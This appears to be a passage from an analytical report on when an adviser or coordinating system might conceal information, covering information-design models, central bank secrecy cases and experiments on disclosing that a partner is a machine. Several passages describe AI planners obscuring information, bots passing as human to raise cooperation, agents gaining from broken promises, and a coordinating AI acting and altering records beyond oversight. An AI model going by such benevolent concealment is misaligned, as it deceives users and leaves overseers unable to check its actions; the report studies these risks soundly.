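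In these models, users know the rule the adviser follows, but a user who gets a recommendation doesn't know whether it is a test. The navigation company Waze is one real example. According to Kremer and colleagues, a co-founder said that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. They also describe a case in which disclosure went badly. An Israeli court ordered the government to publish how public hospitals performed in child liver transplants. The sample was far too small for the results to be statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad and the operations virtually stopped in Israel.

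### When more route information slows everyone down

Information can harm drivers even when nobody needs to test anything. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road. The southern route follows a wide road and then crosses a narrow bridge. A bridge takes one minute to cross for every 50 cars, and a wide road always takes 25 minutes. Drivers split evenly, so each spends 10 minutes on a bridge and 25 on a wide road, or 35 in all.

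An app tells every driver about a short lane, previously unknown to them, that connects the midpoints of the two routes. Even with all 1,000 cars on it, a bridge takes at most 20 minutes, which is faster than a wide road, so every driver now uses the lane to cross both bridges. The journey takes 40 minutes, but a driver who went back to an old route would take 45.

Traffic engineers have long known that a new road can slow everyone down, an effect called Braess's paradox. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied when learning about an existing road can slow down the drivers who learn about it. This cannot happen if the network is a chain of sections in which every route through a section has at least one road to itself. In any other network, some combination of travel times will produce the paradox. Few real networks have this chain structure,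 so the paradox is hard to rule out. But the theorem does not show that the paradox is common, because it proves only that such travel times exist.

An app designed to minimise the average journey time would tell only 250 of the 1,000 drivers about the lane. Their journeys would take 25 minutes, while the other 750 drivers would take 37.5. The average would be 34.4 minutes, compared with 35 if nobody knew. A city could achieve the 35-minute average openly by closing the lane, much as engineers already use signals to limit entry to motorways. Compared with closing the lane, secrecy would save an average of 37.5 seconds per driver but make three quarters of drivers 2.5 minutes slower.

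This is the only model discussed so far in which a secret rule works. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that drivers choose among the roads they know and never wonder whether there are others. A driver who learned that the app was withholding shortcuts would look for them, and the benefit would disappear as more drivers found them.

Studies of real guidance systems have found modest benefits. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app saves its users 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and 12.5 per cent when it finds them a different route. These estimates cover only the app's users, so other drivers may have become slower. Google's ten-city trial gives better evidence about the effect on all drivers, because Google Research changed the routing for a whole city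 at a time instead of for randomly chosen trips. Average speeds rose slightly. But the trial varied the routes the app gave drivers, not how much it told them, so it cannot show whether withholding information helped.

### AI planners that control what people learn

Newer models put an AI system in the adviser's place. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner that advises people one after another, for example on whether to try a new restaurant. Each person gets a private tip, sees what earlier people chose and how accurate their tips were, and then decides. The planner cannot lie or select facts, and knows no more than the public does. It can only make a tip more or less accurate, and it must pay to do so.

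Suppose earlier choices suggest a 70 per cent chance that the restaurant is good. A tip that is right 60 per cent of the time will not change anyone's mind, so everyone goes, and later people learn nothing from watching them. A planner that wants people to choose well may pay to raise the accuracy to 70 per cent, and then choices reveal information again. Arghal and colleagues prove that this altruistic planner never gains by making a tip less accurate, although it sometimes stops paying for more accurate ones.

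A biased planner, whose goal is to get people to go whether or not the restaurant is good, does benefit from being vague. Once public opinion favours going, it may make its tips just vague enough that bad news cannot put anyone off. In simulations about buying a car that was in fact bad, biased planners cut welfare by 40 to 50 per cent. Language models playing the planner behaved much as the theory predicts, obscuring information when they had a reason to, and for most states of public opinion their choices were within 10 per cent of the best policy.

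The altruistic planner gains nothing from giving vague tips, because its tips supply the new information and a better tip helps both the person who gets it and everyone who watches. In Kremer, Mansour and Perry's model, by contrast, new information comes only when a user tries an option that looks worse.

Vagueness can also help when a planner wants people to differ. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a platform that knows what its users like and advises developers on how to tune their AI agents. Every developer wants to match users' tastes exactly, but the platform also wants some variety. It therefore adds a random error to each recommendation and arranges the errors to cancel out across developers. Each developer still does best to follow its slightly wrong advice.

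*The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models a planner who controls how much of the population each person can see. With a restricted view, people mostly see others who reason almost as deeply as they do, so they overestimate how sophisticated everyone is. If each step down in sophistication halves a person's chance of being seen, the deepest thinkers come to believe that the average depth of reasoning is twice its true value. Where effort brings greater returns when others also try hard, this overestimate can raise total effort. Where people need to coordinate, full transparency gives the most stable and equal results. The gain in effort depends on people never correcting their false belief, and it does not necessarily improve welfare, since people may be exhausting themselves competing against rivals who do not exist.

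Concealment can also concern who is acting. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models people splitting money in pairs. One person proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People copy whoever earns more, and without help they drift towards offering nothing and accepting anything. Artificial agents took part in about a tenth of the encounters and tried to make people fairer by favouring generous offers and giving people as much as they held out for.

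When people did not know that the agents were artificial, either fairness spread, nothing changed, or people came to demand so much that they rejected every offer from another person and made deals only with the machines. In the last case, this well-meant hidden intervention left people with nothing from about nine encounters in ten. Changing which offers the agents accepted avoided that outcome, but the designers would have had to know about the danger.

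Cimpeanu and Stewart then let the agents reveal that they were artificial. The agents could often achieve their own highest payoff without deception, provided that people did not change their behaviour too much and that honesty helped the agents judge what people would accept. This does not show that honesty maximizes welfare. In a second game, players repeatedly decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. There, honesty usually made it harder for an agent to find a strategy that kept people cooperating, except when people became more tolerant or more productive on learning that they were dealing with a machine.

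### What a deployed adviser would lack

The persuasion and testing models assume that the adviser keeps to its rule, that people know what the adviser is trying to achieve, and that they follow advice only when it is in their interest. These assumptions may not hold for a real advice system.

A well-meaning adviser would find the rule harder to keep. Suppose there are 100 users, only the second may test option two, and option one has just paid 3. Under the rule, nobody tests. But on average, a test would lower the second user's payoff by 3 and raise the payoff of each of the 98 later users by 0.2, or 19.6 in total, so an adviser that cares about the total would want to break the rule. If users expected this, they would ignore a recommendation of option two, because it would no longer mean that option one had paid less than 1. The policy that allows later testers weakens the temptation but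 does not remove it, because an earlier test still helps more people. The well-meaning central bank in Barro and Gordon's model faces the same problem.

As with a central bank, the solution is a published rule that the operator cannot change unnoticed. But few users of a navigation app know what rule it follows, and a system that learns from data may have no written rule to publish. The person harmed would not notice a breach either, because the second user learns the reward from option two but never the reward from option one. Only someone with access to the adviser's records could detect the breach.

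The objective is often unclear as well. Kremer and colleagues treat the travel site TripAdvisor as close to a benevolent planner because it earns money from advertising and so benefits from satisfied visitors. But an advertiser might want something else, and the site keeps its ranking formula secret. In *Steering the Herd*, the altruistic and the biased planner use the same tool, and people can tell them apart only because every choice of accuracy is public. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend that mediators state their reasons for intervening, which would help if someone could check that those were the real reasons.

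In these models, users' willingness to refuse bad advice protects them, but it is probably the weakest of the three assumptions in practice. Many people follow a navigation app out of habit and have no time to work out what a recommendation implies. If the second of 100 users always obeyed, an adviser maximizing the total payoff would order a test whenever option one had paid less than about 4.1, which happens 85 per cent of the time. The second user's average payoff would fall from 2 to about 0.7. Kamenica and Gentzkow's ceiling would not apply either, because it assumes that the audience weighs what it hears.

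## What happened when central banks acted in secret

The models in the last two sections show when secrecy would help under certain assumptions. Central banks have had to decide whether to act in secret without knowing if those assumptions hold. They have withheld policy decisions for weeks, hidden rescue loans for more than a year and traded currencies without announcing it. Courts, auditors and economists later examined some of these cases, so there is evidence on whether the secrecy was needed and whom it harmed.

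### The Federal Reserve defends secrecy in court

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy in the United States, met about once a month in the 1970s and told the Federal Reserve's traders in New York how to buy and sell government bonds until the next meeting. Those trades raise or lower the amount banks have available to lend. The committee published its instructions, called the Domestic Policy Directive, only after they had expired. Each directive was therefore a secret decision made under a public rule, like a quiet release that the fuel exchange's regulator had authorised in advance.

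In March 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked the Fed for prompt access to its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges US agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Fed refused and Merrill sued. The court papers gave the public its first detailed account of why the Fed wanted secrecy. *Monetary Mystique* (Goodfriend, 1986) draws on those papers.

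Fed officials told the courts that prompt publication would let large speculators profit, but not small investors. They said markets might also misread a vaguely worded directive and move interest rates in ways the committee had not intended. The committee might feel bound to instructions it later wanted to change, and interest rates would jump when the committee wanted them to move gradually. Dealers in government bonds would then demand a higher return for the extra risk. The Fed's staff estimated that this could cost the Treasury nearly $300 million a year on about $350 billion of debt, or roughly 0.08 percentage points of interest.

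Merrill won in the trial court in 1976 and again on appeal. In 1979 the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that the Fed could delay publication slightly if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests. Six experts, including Milton Friedman, gave evidence for Merrill that prompt publication would improve monetary policy. Judge Gasch deferred to the Fed, holding that this was a dispute about economic theory that he lacked the expertise to settle (opinion circulated to the committee by Altmann, 1981). He also found it undisputed that publication would reduce the Fed's trading profits.

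Both sides agreed that nobody could know the exact effect of publication, because the Fed had never tried it. The judge conceded that his reasoning "potentially proves far too much", since any agency could claim that it withheld information to do its job. He limited the ruling to the facts of the case, but the Fed could still keep withholding information without ever testing its belief that openness would do harm.

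Goodfriend, himself a vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found the Fed's arguments weak. Firms were already paying "Fed watchers" to guess what the committee had decided. Publication would have given everyone the information for free and freed the watchers for other work. Secrecy did not prevent markets from overreacting either, because traders reacted to speeches, money supply figures and the Fed's own trades. If the directive was too vague to publish safely, the committee could write it more clearly. If the Fed could predict interest rates better than the market, it could publish its predictions too.

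Goodfriend accepted that secrecy could benefit society under some conditions. Svensson (2022), in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, nevertheless called Goodfriend's critique devastating and noted that the Fed took many years to change course.

Merrill's challenge had mixed effects on openness. In April 1975, a month after his request, the committee cut the delay in publishing its decisions from 90 days to 45. In May 1976, two months after losing in the trial court, it shortened the delay again and began publishing each decision a few days after the next meeting. But Merrill had also asked for the factual parts of the committee's detailed minutes, and that same month the committee stopped keeping those minutes, which it had kept since 1936.

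Even if the Fed had published the directive promptly, people might have learned little from it. From late 1982 the New York traders worked to a target for how much banks borrowed from the Fed, and that target was not in the directive. A duty to publish one particular document can therefore leave the decision that matters unpublished.

The Fed began announcing its decisions on 4 February 1994, when it raised interest rates for the first time in five years and issued a statement the same day. From July 1995 the statements gave the new target rate as a number. Lawyers for the Fed's rate-setting committee had earlier told a court that the market's uncertainty was "itself a tool of monetary policy". Central banks now try to reduce that uncertainty by publishing guidance about future interest rates. The Fed has kept announcing its decisions for more than thirty years, though one institution's change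 of practice is not a controlled test.

### What publishing transcripts did to the discussion

Until October 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee did not know that the Fed kept transcripts of what they said in meetings. Staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over the tapes, but they typed them up first and kept the transcripts. Pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez led to the disclosure, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts after five years.

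Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that this would stop members from testing half-formed ideas and turn the public record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used the discovery as a natural experiment. They analysed 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, counting contributions and using a topic model, a program that groups words into recurring themes, to measure what each person talked about. Before November 1993 members thought they were speaking in private, and afterwards they expected the public to read every word. Meetings then became more scripted, with less back and forth and more numbers.

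The economy also changed over those years, which could have altered the discussions, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so they should react more strongly to an audience. In the first part of each meeting, when members present their prepared views of the economy, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics. In the second part, when members respond to the chairman's proposal, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

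Publication thus seems to have made people prepare better and disagree less. Hansen and colleagues judged that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the drop in disagreement, because after the change newcomers had more influence on which topics their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, went on to discuss. This influence on discussion does not establish that the committee chose better interest rates.

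For a coordinating AI system, the comparable choice is between reporting each intervention and publishing the reasoning behind it. The Fed's experience gives clearer support to reporting each intervention.

### The Bank of England's secret loans

Bank rescues are the hardest case for openness, and the Bank of England had reason to think so after it arranged to lend to Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in September 2007. The Bank meant to announce the loan itself, but the press reported it first. In the speech *Between feast and famine*, Hauser (2016), an executive director of the Bank, recalls that long queues formed at the branches and that the government had to guarantee deposits to calm people.

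A year later two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), ran short of money after the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Lloyds TSB had agreed to take over HBOS. But on Saturday 27 September 2008, HBOS warned the Lloyds chairman that it might not be able to open on Monday. It did open, and two days later the Bank of England began lending to it.

*Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Bank's governing body commissioned it from Ian Plenderleith, a retired Bank official.

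| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2008 | The Bank of England begins lending to HBOS |
| 7 October | It begins lending to RBS |
| 8 October | The government announces a plan to put capital into the banks |
| 14 October | The Treasury begins to guarantee part of the lending |
| 17 October | The lending peaks at £61.5 billion (£61.6 billion in press reports from 2009) |
| 19 November | Lloyds shareholders approve the takeover of HBOS |
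| 16 December | RBS finishes repaying |
| 16 January 2009 | HBOS finishes repaying |
| 24 November 2009 | The Bank discloses the loans |

Plenderleith found it remarkable that lending on this scale stayed hidden. It stayed hidden partly because the Bank's sterling loans were in Treasury bills instead of cash. Treasury bills are short-term government debt that banks can easily exchange for cash, and the Bank took mortgages and other loans as security for them. A cash loan would have shown up in the Bank's published weekly balance sheet, as the Northern Rock loan had, but these swaps did not.

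The Bank had also been lending the same kind of bills to many banks since April under a public scheme, so traders could not tell the secret bills from the others. Under a trust arrangement, HBOS and RBS did not have to record the Bank's claim on their mortgages in a public register. Both had repaid by the end of the Bank's financial year in February, so its annual report showed no outstanding loan. Income from much larger programmes partly masked the income from the rescue.

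Beyond omitting information, the Bank came close to disguising its secret loans, because they looked just like public ones. Plenderleith calls the public scheme "camouflage", although the Bank had set it up for another purpose.

### Who knew and who did not

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, authorised the loans. The Bank's Governor consulted a small committee of members of the Court, its governing body. The Bank told its external auditors about the loans in February 2009 and the Court's audit committee in May. The rest of the Court did not learn of them until they were made public in November.

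One of the Court's jobs was to oversee the Bank's exposure to loss, and at the peak £50.9 billion of the lending had no Treasury guarantee. Plenderleith still considered the delay reasonable, partly because several Court members sat on the boards of other financial firms.

Some members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, did not know either when they met on 8 October, a week after the lending began. Plenderleith accepted that they might have judged the crisis more serious if they had known that two banks needed emergency loans. He doubted that this affected their decisions much, since the government announced its plan for the banks that same day. The committee cut interest rates by half a percentage point at that meeting and by four more points over the next five meetings. Officials who hide something from traders can also end up hiding it from colleagues who need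 it for a different decision, which could have mattered more in a slower crisis.

Parliament did not know about the Treasury's guarantee, which the National Audit Office (2009) put at £18 billion. Ministers normally notify Parliament when they take on a liability like this. If it has to stay confidential, they can instead tell the chairs of the Treasury Committee and the Public Accounts Committee, but Darling told neither chair.

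The Treasury Committee concluded that the Treasury had broken its own guidelines, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010). The committee understood why Darling had wanted absolute secrecy, but thought the Treasury had been too influenced by the assumption that it would have to notify the chairs in writing, when officials could have briefed them orally. The Public Accounts Committee was less forgiving and found that there could be "no excuse for flouting Parliamentary procedure", as quoted by Mortgage Solutions (2010).

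The MPs' argument was stronger. The Bank feared a run by depositors and lenders, but an oral briefing for two committee chairs would have added only a small risk of a leak, and it would have let Parliament question a very large commitment of public money while it was still in force.

### Whether the secrecy helped

Plenderleith judged that the Bank was right to try to keep the loans secret, given how fragile markets were and what had happened at Northern Rock. None of the people he interviewed disagreed, although many of them had taken part in the events. He thought it very probable that, without the loans, HBOS would have had to close within days. Both banks repaid in full, and the public sector made about £175 million.

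These are good reasons to think the lending worked, but they are little evidence that the secrecy helped. Plenderleith wrote that it was impossible to separate the effect of the loans from that of the other rescue measures, and the effect of keeping the loans secret is even harder to isolate.

The timing of the disclosure is also open to question. In Plenderleith's view, the Bank needed to wait until HBOS and RBS had a credible future without emergency loans and the financial system could absorb the news. The Bank considered disclosure in September and October 2009 and decided that it could not rule out harm. It had no regular procedure for reviewing that decision. It disclosed the loans in November partly because the Chancellor had just settled the two banks' involvement in another support scheme, and partly because the National Audit Office planned to publish a report covering the loans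 on 4 December.

Markets barely reacted to news of the loans, and Plenderleith took this as support for the Bank's decision to wait. But the calm reaction does not show that the full delay was necessary, because markets would have reacted the same way if the loans had already been safe to disclose months earlier.

### The Lloyds shareholders

The secrecy most directly affected Lloyds shareholders, who voted on the takeover of HBOS six days after its emergency borrowing peaked at £25.4 billion. The Lloyds board knew about the loans but did not mention them in the 289-page circular it sent shareholders, which credited HBOS's cash management systems with getting it through periods of stress. The circular also left out a facility under which Lloyds was lending HBOS up to £10 billion. Of the votes cast, 96 per cent were in favour of the takeover.

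After the disclosure, George Osborne, the opposition's finance spokesman, said that the secrecy had misled these shareholders. City A.M.'s *Darling and Osborne clash on secret loans* reports that Darling told critics that the banking system had been close to meltdown and that disclosure could have caused a run.

About 5,800 shareholders sued the Lloyds chairman and four other directors for about £385 million. They lost, but the judge held that the circular should have disclosed both the Bank of England's loans and the Lloyds facility, in terms that would not set off damaging speculation (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, summary of *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others*, 2019). To make an informed choice, shareholders needed to know that HBOS had survived only by borrowing outside both the market and the central bank's ordinary lending.

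The judge did not think that the directors had deliberately concealed the loans. They had assumed, without properly considering the question or taking advice on it, that they could treat the loans as part of ordinary central bank funding. Shareholders still knew no more than if the board had decided to hide the loans.

The claim failed because the shareholders could not show that disclosure would have changed the outcome. About 1.4 billion votes would have had to switch sides. The judge also considered whether disclosure would have brought HBOS down before the vote. He accepted that the authorities greatly feared this, but concluded that it probably would not have happened. Expert witnesses on both sides thought HBOS's share price would have fallen by 15 per cent at most.

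He gave several reasons why Northern Rock was a poor guide. Investors already knew that HBOS was in trouble, and a takeover was in sight. Officials would have controlled the wording of the announcement, and by then the Bank of England was willing to do whatever was necessary to keep banks supplied with cash. He thought the press report of the £10 billion Lloyds facility, published soon after the circular, was a better guide. The report had no significant effect on either bank's share price.

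This is the closest the case comes to testing the secrecy, and it favours openness. But the judge was considering a carefully worded disclosure in November, after the government had promised new capital. There was no such promise on 1 October, and the danger of a run may well have been real then. If the judge and Plenderleith are both right, complete secrecy was needed for only a matter of weeks, but the Bank maintained it for almost fourteen months.

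### Making the next rescue easier to hide

Plenderleith wanted the Bank to be able to lend secretly again. He recommended that it stop publishing its weekly balance sheet at a suitable time. He also suggested that banks routinely sell or lend out more of their reserve assets, so that a bank receiving secret help would not stand out. The second idea goes beyond withholding a figure, because regulators would be shaping ordinary market activity partly to hide a rescue.

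The Bank of England had published its balance sheet weekly since 1844. During the Northern Rock crisis, people who knew the balance sheet well had followed the size of the Bank's loan to Northern Rock through a line called "other assets". In 2009 Parliament removed the legal duty to publish it. *Changes to the Bank's weekly reporting regime* (Bank of England, 2014) describes the weekly report that replaced it in October 2014. The new report covered more than 90 per cent of the balance sheet by value, but left out the total and the items that could reveal a rescue. The Bank publishes those figures five quarters later.

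The Bank reasoned that secrecy about a loan helps only for a time, so it could reconcile stability with openness by delaying disclosure. It announced the change in advance so that nobody would take it as a sign of a rescue in progress. The rule for handling secret cases was therefore public, and it worked partly because the Bank adopted it in a calm period. If an operator stops publishing a figure only when it has something to hide, people can infer from the omission that it is hiding something.

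Officials also tightened the supervision of secret loans. Hauser describes the arrangements as they stood in 2016. The Chancellor had to approve all emergency lending outside the Bank's published facilities. If a loan had a government guarantee and needed to stay secret, senior officials would brief the chairs of the key parliamentary committees orally, and the government would tell Parliament in full as soon as possible after the danger had passed. The Governor and the Chancellor had also agreed to discuss every three months whether they could disclose guaranteed loans.

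These arrangements have a gap because the briefing covers only the guarantee. Under the rule as Hauser states it, the committee chairs need not be told about a loan that the Bank makes at its own risk, and most of the lending at the peak in 2008 was at the Bank's own risk.

Hauser also recalls a case that shows why the timing of a report to a supervisor matters. In October 1984 the Bank gave Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, half an hour to decide whether to guarantee a large loan to a small bank, Johnson Matthey Bankers. The Bank had been working on the rescue for some time. Lawson knew about the intervention before it happened, but had almost no time to examine it.

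### Naming borrowers in the United States

American law moved towards requiring the Federal Reserve to name the banks it lent to. In 2008 the news company Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve Board which banks had taken emergency loans that spring. The Board refused, arguing that publication would stigmatise the borrowers and discourage banks from seeking help in future. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors*, a trial judge ordered the Board to release the records in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in March 2010.

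The Board had relied on an exemption for commercial information obtained from outside the government. The appeals court held that records of the Board's own loans did not qualify. The Board would have to ask Congress if it wanted an exemption for information that could make its lending less effective. Judge Gasch had deferred to the Fed's view of what secrecy achieved, but the appeals court would not add an exemption to the law based on that view. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2011, and the Fed released the records later that month.

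By then Congress had set a rule for future loans in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. About two years after making a loan from its discount window, the standing facility for lending to banks, the Fed publishes details including the borrower's name, the amount and the collateral. The Bank of England publishes its figures sooner, but only as totals, without naming banks.

Economists have measured some of the harm that can come from naming banks that borrow from the government. Anbil (*Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, 2018) studied loans that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government agency, made to banks during the Great Depression. The loans were secret until August 1932, when officials unexpectedly began publishing partial lists of borrowers. Banks on the lists lost 5 to 7 per cent more of their deposits than similar banks whose names stayed secret.

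That is good evidence that naming a bank during a crisis can hurt it. But federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so depositors had more reason to withdraw their money than most would have today. The study also did not examine the effect of publishing names two years later.

*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much banks would pay to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. The Fed was then also auctioning loans to groups of banks, and banks often bid higher rates in the auctions than the discount window charged. At the height of the crisis they would pay about 0.44 percentage points extra, and 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed. On a one-year loan of $1 billion, these premiums would come to $4.4 million and $12.6 million.

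The Fed was not publishing borrowers' names at the time, yet banks still paid to avoid the stigma of borrowing from it, which secrecy was supposed to prevent. They apparently feared that others would work out who had borrowed. Similarly, between 2006 and 2008, a single line in the Bank of England's weekly balance sheet helped to deter banks from using its standing facility, even though the line named nobody. Partial secrecy can therefore fail to reassure the people it is meant to protect.

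### Secret currency trading

Governments and central banks also buy and sell currencies to influence exchange rates, sometimes without saying so. In October 2022, Japan's finance ministry bought yen without confirming it at the time. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had bought about ¥6.3 trillion. Officials may hope that speculators will be more cautious if they cannot tell when the government is trading, and a failed secret attempt damages their credibility less than a failed public one.

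*When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* (Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues, 2019) examined daily data from 33 countries between 1995 and 2011. Intervention often smoothed exchange rates. But to move a flexible exchange rate to a different level, authorities generally had to trade large amounts publicly and back the trades with official statements. Secrecy therefore seems to have made it harder to shift the rate. The comparison between secret and public trades is imperfect, because governments choose when to trade in secret and may do so when they already expect to fail.

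### What limited the secrecy

The secrecy was limited largely because people had to maintain it. The Bank of England had a legal framework for emergency lending and needed the Chancellor's approval. Its staff had to value mortgages, prepare contracts and transfer Treasury bills. Plenderleith warned that such a complex operation inevitably involves enough people to risk leaks. The staff also kept proper records, which allowed him to reconstruct their decisions four years later and a court to examine some of the consequences eleven years later.

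A coordinating AI system might face few of these limits. The software that runs the fuel exchange could detect the shortage, release the fuel and write the daily bulletin without a colleague's help or agreement, and there might be nobody to leak the news. Later review of the decision would depend on what records the operator had required and whether the system could alter them. The Bank's good conduct in keeping records is therefore weak evidence about what such a system would do.

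The central bank cases provide some evidence for one of the four conditions for benevolent concealment, that disclosure makes the collective outcome worse. This evidence is fairly strong when disclosure would identify a fragile bank to its depositors during a crisis, but much weaker for routine policy decisions. None of the cases shows that telling a supervisor in confidence did any harm.

These cases are also a biased sample, because secrets that were never discovered can't be studied. All of these secrets eventually came out, and most had a planned end or an outside auditor. The known cases therefore probably make official secrecy look shorter and better supervised than it has been.

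## Experiments on whether people cooperate less when told about the machine

Experiments can test the effects of disclosure on a small scale, which can't be done for an event like the Bank of England's secret lending in October 2008. Experimenters give people the same game and the same partner, vary what they say about the partner, and measure how people's behavior differs. Most of these experiments test only the disclosure that the partner is a machine. If that fact alone makes people cooperate less, a system scored on cooperation will score higher if it passes as human.

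### The prisoner's dilemma and the 2019 result

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. One common version gives these points to the player choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish a defection in a later round.

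In 2019 Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, reported an experiment in which 698 people from the United States and Canada played at least 50 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. About half played another person. The rest played a program called S++, which rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others:

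| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of how the bot plays from the effect of its label. Overall, people cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with humans, so the program played well. But labelling it as a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. People cooperated more with a bot they believed was human than with a real human, and less when they knew it was a bot. This second gap closed late in the game only because cooperation between humans had declined.

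The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done so far, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. The team also told 190 people, before they played a known bot, that the data suggested they would do better to treat it as a human, but the message barely changed how they behaved.

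The program's own learning may have further reduced cooperation. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, starting at 3, the value of mutual cooperation. The estimate falls when partners defect, and a lower estimate makes the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when people knew they were facing a bot.

People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the deception probably left many participants better off. This is a small case of benevolent concealment with a measured benefit. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not conclude from this that bots should pass as human. They thought people would first have to agree to such a policy, since a bot cannot ask permission case by case without revealing what it is.

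The team ran its sessions between December 2017 and January 2018, with a program that could not talk to its partners. Both facts affect how far the result applies to current systems.

### Partners that can talk

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a similar game at two British universities between March and June 2026. The partner was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and they told players in the instructions that it was an AI. Each side got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

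With those numbers, defecting once against a cooperator gains 7 points. If the partner then never cooperates again, the defector loses 13 points in each later round, or 52 points over the average of four later rounds. Cooperation therefore makes sense for anyone who expects the partner to cooperate too. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so whether the players cooperate depends on what each expects the other to do.

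| Partner | Chat | People | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Once, before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | About 8 points less than with the AI |

A single conversation produced almost all of the increase in cooperation. About 40 per cent of participants seemed to follow a policy of always defecting when there was no chat, but almost none did when there was. The AI opened by cooperating in about nine out of ten games or more, and when cooperation broke down, the human nearly always defected first.

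The 8-point gap in the AI's favour was borderline statistically significant and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games. The result is enough to show that people cooperated with a known AI at least as readily as with a person. Talking seems to have made the difference. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, in which even pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines.

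However, this experiment does not show that disclosure leaves cooperation unchanged. It had no group in which the AI passed as human, and people might have cooperated even more with such an AI. It also had no group of human pairs without chat, so it is unclear whether the 49 per cent was lower because the partner was a machine. The comparison with humans is also a little uneven, because participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds to chat with another person.

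*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the label itself. Its 1,152 participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before every choice. The AI agents were language models that were either selfish and looked after themselves, cooperative and tried to help, or fair and balanced their own gain against the group's while slightly favouring their own. In the main experiment, participants knew whether each partner was a machine. Fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did. Selfish and cooperative agents both drew much less, though the cooperative ones always kept their promises and were safe to exploit.

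The team then repeated the experiment without telling people what their partners were, and the key results did not change. Some participants may have guessed, but this is still good evidence that how an agent behaves can matter more than what people are told it is.

The fair agents also broke some of their promises. Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that broke promises occasionally. This is only a correlation, and the agents differed in other ways, but it should worry anyone planning to train a system on cooperation alone. Such a system could learn that occasionally breaking a promise raises its score, even if it never needs to hide that it is a machine.

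### Groups and bargaining

A coordinating system usually deals with many people at once, and they mostly see totals or prices. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a test of a similar setting. The 236 participants played in groups of four, each made up of three humans and one simple program. In each of ten rounds, a player received 100 tokens and could put any number into a shared account. The software multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who contributed it.

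Half of the groups believed that the fourth player was an AI, and the other half believed it was human. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower in the groups that believed it was an AI, and the statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Excluding the 44 people who had doubts about who was in their group did not change the conclusion.

Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had given. Their own contributions barely differed whether the program always gave everything, gave nothing or matched the previous average. Mutzner and colleagues think this is why the label did not matter. They contrast their result with that of Makovi and colleagues, who found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

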